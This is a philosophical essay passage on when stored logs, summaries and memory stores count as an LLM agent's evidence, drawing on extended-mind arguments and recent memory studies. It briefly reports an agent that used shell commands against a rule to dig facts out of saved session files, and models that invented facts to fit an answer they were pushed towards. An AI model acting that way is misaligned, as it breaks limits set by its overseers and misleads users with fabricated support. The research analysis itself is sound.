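Perrine concludes that we are unlikely to find a good account, but his examples are still useful here. Ray has his studies but bases his belief on prejudice, so showing that an agent has a log wouldn't show that it based its conclusion on the log. Hal's memories come to him without a search, which suggests that an agent could have evidence because the harness reliably supplies it, even if the agent never looks for it.

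### Otto's notebook and the agent's files

Feldman and McCain are concerned with what is stored in a person's mind, and a disk isn't obviously part of an agent's mind. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum, recalls that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address in it and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she consulted her memory, and Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed it before he consulted his notebook. They think that saying he believed only that the notebook contained the address adds "one step too many" to every explanation of what he does.

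The comparison with memory depends on how Otto uses the notebook. He always has it with him, can consult it easily, and trusts what he reads without further thought. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it.

An agent's summary fits this description quite well. The harness puts it into the context at every step, and the model tends to treat it as established and usually wrote it from conclusions it had already drawn. The diachronic theorist can therefore reply to Barnett, whose detective found his old conclusion in a long-lost diary, that a diary rediscovered after years is less like memory than a notebook is when its owner uses it all day. But automatic trust can be misplaced. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who believes the museum is on 51st Street because he wrote down that address by mistake.

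The log fits less well. The agent can reach it easily if it knows the path, and would probably believe the figures if it read them. But Otto had accepted what his notebook contains, whereas the log is raw material from which the agent drew something it accepted. If past acceptance were not required, a readable file the agent had never opened might count as its memory.

Treating an unopened log as memory also raises a problem. Clark and Chalmers emphasise that the notebook actively guides behaviour, since Otto walks to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st because their notebooks list different addresses. But if someone altered the figures in the log at step 60 and the agent never reopened it, the recommendation at step 90 would be the same. A defender could reply that Inga's memory does nothing either while she is thinking about something else, and that it is enough that she would consult it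 when she needed the address. By that standard, which is McCain's condition again, the log is part of the agent's memory only if the agent would open it when the cause of the timeouts was in question.

### The log in four situations

The claim about version 2.3 came from the engineer's message, so only the claim that driver X causes the timeouts is at issue here. Suppose that the agent makes this claim at step 90 in each of these situations:

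- Reread: the log is on disk, the summary gives its path, and the agent reads it again at step 88.
- Unopened: the log is on disk and the summary gives its path, but the agent never opens it again.
- Unlinked: the log is on disk, but nothing in the context mentions where it is.
- Deleted: no copy of the log remains.

On Feldman's view, the agent has the log as evidence only when it rereads it. McCain's view probably doesn't add the unopened log, because the agent in that case considered what causes the timeouts without opening the file, which suggests that it wasn't disposed to open it. If being able to retrieve the evidence is enough, the agent has the unopened log and perhaps the unlinked one, which it could find by listing the files on the disk. None of these views counts the deleted log as evidence the agent has. On Weatherson's view, the count of 31 timeouts could have remained evidence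 after the log was gone if the agent had retained it, but the summary left it out.

The accounts of basing give these verdicts on the claim about driver X:

| Account | Log reread | Log linked but unopened | Log unlinked or deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diachronic | Based on the log through both readings, if both had an influence | Based on the log through the first reading | Based on the log through the first reading |
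| Synchronic | Based on the summary line and on the log, if the log makes a difference | Based on the summary line, perhaps including the link | Based on the summary line |
| Dispositional | Based on the log if the agent would reconsider on learning that it was corrupt | The same test, which the link makes easier to pass | The same test, which the agent may fail because the line names no source |
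| Doxastic | Based on the log if the agent takes its figures to be good evidence; Ye adds that this must help explain the claim | Based on the log if the agent takes it to be a good reason; on Ye's version, only if the link helps the agent to rely on the line for that reason | Based on the log if the agent still credits it; on Ye's version, only on the summary line |
| Testimony | Based on the agent's own reading as well as the report | Based on a report whose source the agent could check | Based on a report |
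| Denial | Based on nothing | Based on nothing | Based on nothing |

The unlinked and deleted logs are in the same column because the agent's context is the same in both cases, and the only difference is what the agent could do next.

The synchronic verdict on the reread log needs explanation because the line and the log now both point to driver X, so removing either one might change nothing. McCain's definition allows for this. If, without the line, the log would have led the agent to blame driver X and a different log would not have, then the log is part of the basis, even though the line would have been enough on its own.

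### What agents do with stored evidence

Several of these verdicts depend on what an agent would do with a stored file. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested a harness that saved the full history to disk before each compaction and gave the file's location in the summary, as in the linked cases above. On long research and programming tasks, this did not beat plain summaries. In a test of reproducing research papers, two models with contexts of about a million tokens scored close to what they had scored with plain summaries, while the score of GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller context, fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers used three papers and ran each configuration twice per paper, so the size of that fall is uncertain. We also can't tell from the scores whether the agents left the saved history unopened or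 opened it and gained nothing.

For the two models with long contexts, scores also held up whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. Salle and colleagues suggest this is because the agents' work was in files, which they could reread as they continued. An agent may therefore make good use of stored material that is part of its current work, even if an archive of its old history doesn't help it.

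Information that exists only in the conversation is harder to recover. The researchers took 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions and checked whether the next summary kept them. Summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of those about how to work and 36.8 per cent of those about what to leave alone. If the engineer's remark about version 2.3 had arrived in conversation, the agent could reopen the log to recover the counts, but it might have no file from which to recover "not tested".

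Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, looked more directly at whether an agent consults a store. In one run, the agent had a store with four notes relevant to its coding task, tools for reading them, and guidance on using the tools, but it made no memory calls in 114 turns. When the harness instead placed a short index of the notes in the context, the agent in one run used its first three tool calls to fetch exactly the three notes listed. The notes were useful in both cases, but the agent read them only after something in its context pointed to them.

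Saha also tested repeated compaction. An agent saw ten invented facts once, in a file that Saha then deleted, and went on to a long audit of program files. Without a memory store, the agent went through 108 compactions, and 106 of the summaries contained none of the ten facts. The other two contained all ten, because one of the agent's searches had accidentally brought the facts back into its context. The facts disappeared again at the next compaction.

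In a second run, the harness inserted all ten facts into the context after each of the 138 compactions. The agent reported them correctly at the end, although 85 of the 138 summaries, including the last, contained none of them, so its access to the facts did not depend on the summaries. However, insertion preserved only what was in the store. The agent lost track of the audit itself and at one point was working on "Phase 52", although the audit had only sixteen phases.

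The agent without a store also reported all ten facts at the end. The final instructions required them, so it searched the harness's saved session files until it found them, despite a rule against using shell commands. An agent can therefore sometimes recover evidence that its summary doesn't link to, and with far less effort than Sara's years of therapy. But this agent could tell that what it had been asked for was missing. Agents probably look for what they know they lack and seldom check what they appear to have already, such as the cause of the timeouts. The evidence for this is thin, since Saha also built the memory system, ran each condition of the compaction test only once, and used a small model for that test.

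Saha argues that automatic delivery makes a store work like memory, while a store the agent must search is more like a reference book. Delivery gives the agent the easy access that Otto has and resembles the way Hal's memories come to him. But Saha's system sensibly labels its notes as unendorsed and tells the agent to verify them, whereas Otto trusts his automatically.

It also matters where the notes came from. Saha's program, not the agent, had put the ten facts into the store, and the first summary had already lost everything the agent read in the file. By Swain's definition, the agent's final report was therefore based on the inserted notes rather than on its first reading. If the agent had written the notes itself after reading the file, the report could have been based on both.

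### Summaries linked to the original record

Some memory systems are designed to get the agent to open its sources at the right moment. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called TierMem, which keeps the full history in numbered, unchanging pages of about 1,000 tokens each. A second layer contains short summaries, each with links to the pages it is based on.

1. It retrieves the most relevant summaries.
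2. A small model, called the router, judges whether they contain enough to answer the question.
3. If they do, the system answers from the summaries alone.
4. If they don't, it reads the linked pages first and then, if necessary, makes a short search through the other pages.
5. It can then save what it found as a new summary, again with links.

On 1,540 questions about long conversations, TierMem's accuracy was 0.851, compared with 0.873 when the system always used the raw pages and 0.755 when it used only summaries. It needed 54.1 per cent fewer input tokens than always using the raw pages, or about 46 per cent fewer including the tokens the router read. Going back to the source for a minority of questions, here 39 per cent, can therefore recover most of the accuracy lost by using summaries.

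Choosing those questions is difficult. The router sent on 71.7 per cent of the questions for which the summary was inadequate but the raw pages contained the answer. It correctly sent on a question about which books Joanna had recommended to Nate, where the summaries mentioned a recommendation but gave no titles. Zhu and colleagues train the router to detect missing details such as exact values and attributions, but it can only detect gaps that leave signs in the summary, and a line like "fixed in 2.3" contains no such sign.

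*Remembering Through Change* (Tang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that work with images. The system could use a linked history of a backpack's states to answer a question about how its price had changed, but would open the original picture to answer one about its zip. In both systems, the agent can answer from the summary or use it to find the original evidence.

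### Whether rereading restores the old basis

If the driver X agent reopens the log at step 88, the log can be part of the basis for its conclusion on both the diachronic and the synchronic account, but only a diachronic theorist will say it was part of the basis all along.

On either account, rereading the log gives the agent a new basis for its conclusion, though it may have the same content as the old one. On the first reading, the agent relied on the fact that 31 of 37 timeouts had gone through driver X. On the second, it might notice that 345 of the 412 requests had gone through that driver, so the timeout rate was about the same without it. It would then drop its claim because of figures that were in the log from the start but had played no part in its first conclusion. Even if the agent reaches the same conclusion again, it has to reason its way there again, just as a diner who got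 her bill back would have to work out the tip again.

The file may also have changed since the agent read it. Many programs append to or overwrite their logs, so the path in the summary could lead to figures the agent never saw. TierMem avoids this problem because its pages don't change.

Another difference is that the agent rereads the log with its earlier conclusion in view. It might look only for confirmation, much as the models in the study by Cox and colleagues sometimes invented facts to fit an answer they had been pushed towards. An engineer could test for this by swapping the log just before step 88 while leaving the summary alone. If the agent still blamed driver X after reading a log that pointed to driver Y, the second reading would have had little effect on its conclusion.

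An agent can save what it learns from rereading as a new record. Zhu and colleagues ran the same 1,540 questions three times and let TierMem save its findings after each pass. The number of questions it answered from summaries alone rose from 932 to 1,245, while accuracy remained at about 0.85. The later answers came from summaries written after the system had received the questions. Repeating the same questions makes saving findings look more useful than it would be in a task where each question is new.

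### What an unopened link contributes

A link to the log lets the log's contents affect the agent's conclusion only if the agent follows it. When Zhu and colleagues removed the links from TierMem, accuracy on questions that required raw pages fell from 81.7 to 77.5 per cent, but accuracy on questions answered from summaries didn't change. This is unsurprising, because the system used the links only to decide which pages to read.

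The link's text is still in the context, however, and can affect the agent. If the summary reads "driver X causes the timeouts (see timeouts.log)" and the agent learns that the log is corrupt, it can connect this news with the claim, which could be enough to satisfy Evans's theory. The link might also make the agent more confident. But the text would have the same effects if the file were empty, so on the synchronic account the link can be part of the basis for the claim, but the log is not.

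A link also does not show that the log supports the claim. In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of ways to record what agents do, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish evidence that supports a conclusion from events that influenced it. A false memory, for example, can cause an action without supporting any conclusion. They call a connection a candidate link when the record shows only that content passed from a source towards a claim, because the source may have contributed to the claim without supporting it. A file path in a summary does not show that the file influenced the claim or that it supports it.

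A stricter rule would at least stop the agent from citing a log it hasn't reopened. Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, propose a "citation lock". An answer may cite only items that the agent opened while preparing it, those items must support every claim in the answer, and an agent that can't meet these conditions must decline to answer. Under this rule, the driver X agent couldn't write "because the log shows it" just because its summary contains a path to the log. A program can check which files the agent opened, but checking whether they support the answer takes judgement. An agent could also open the log, take its answer from the summary line, and cite the log without breaking the rule, as long as the log supported the claim.
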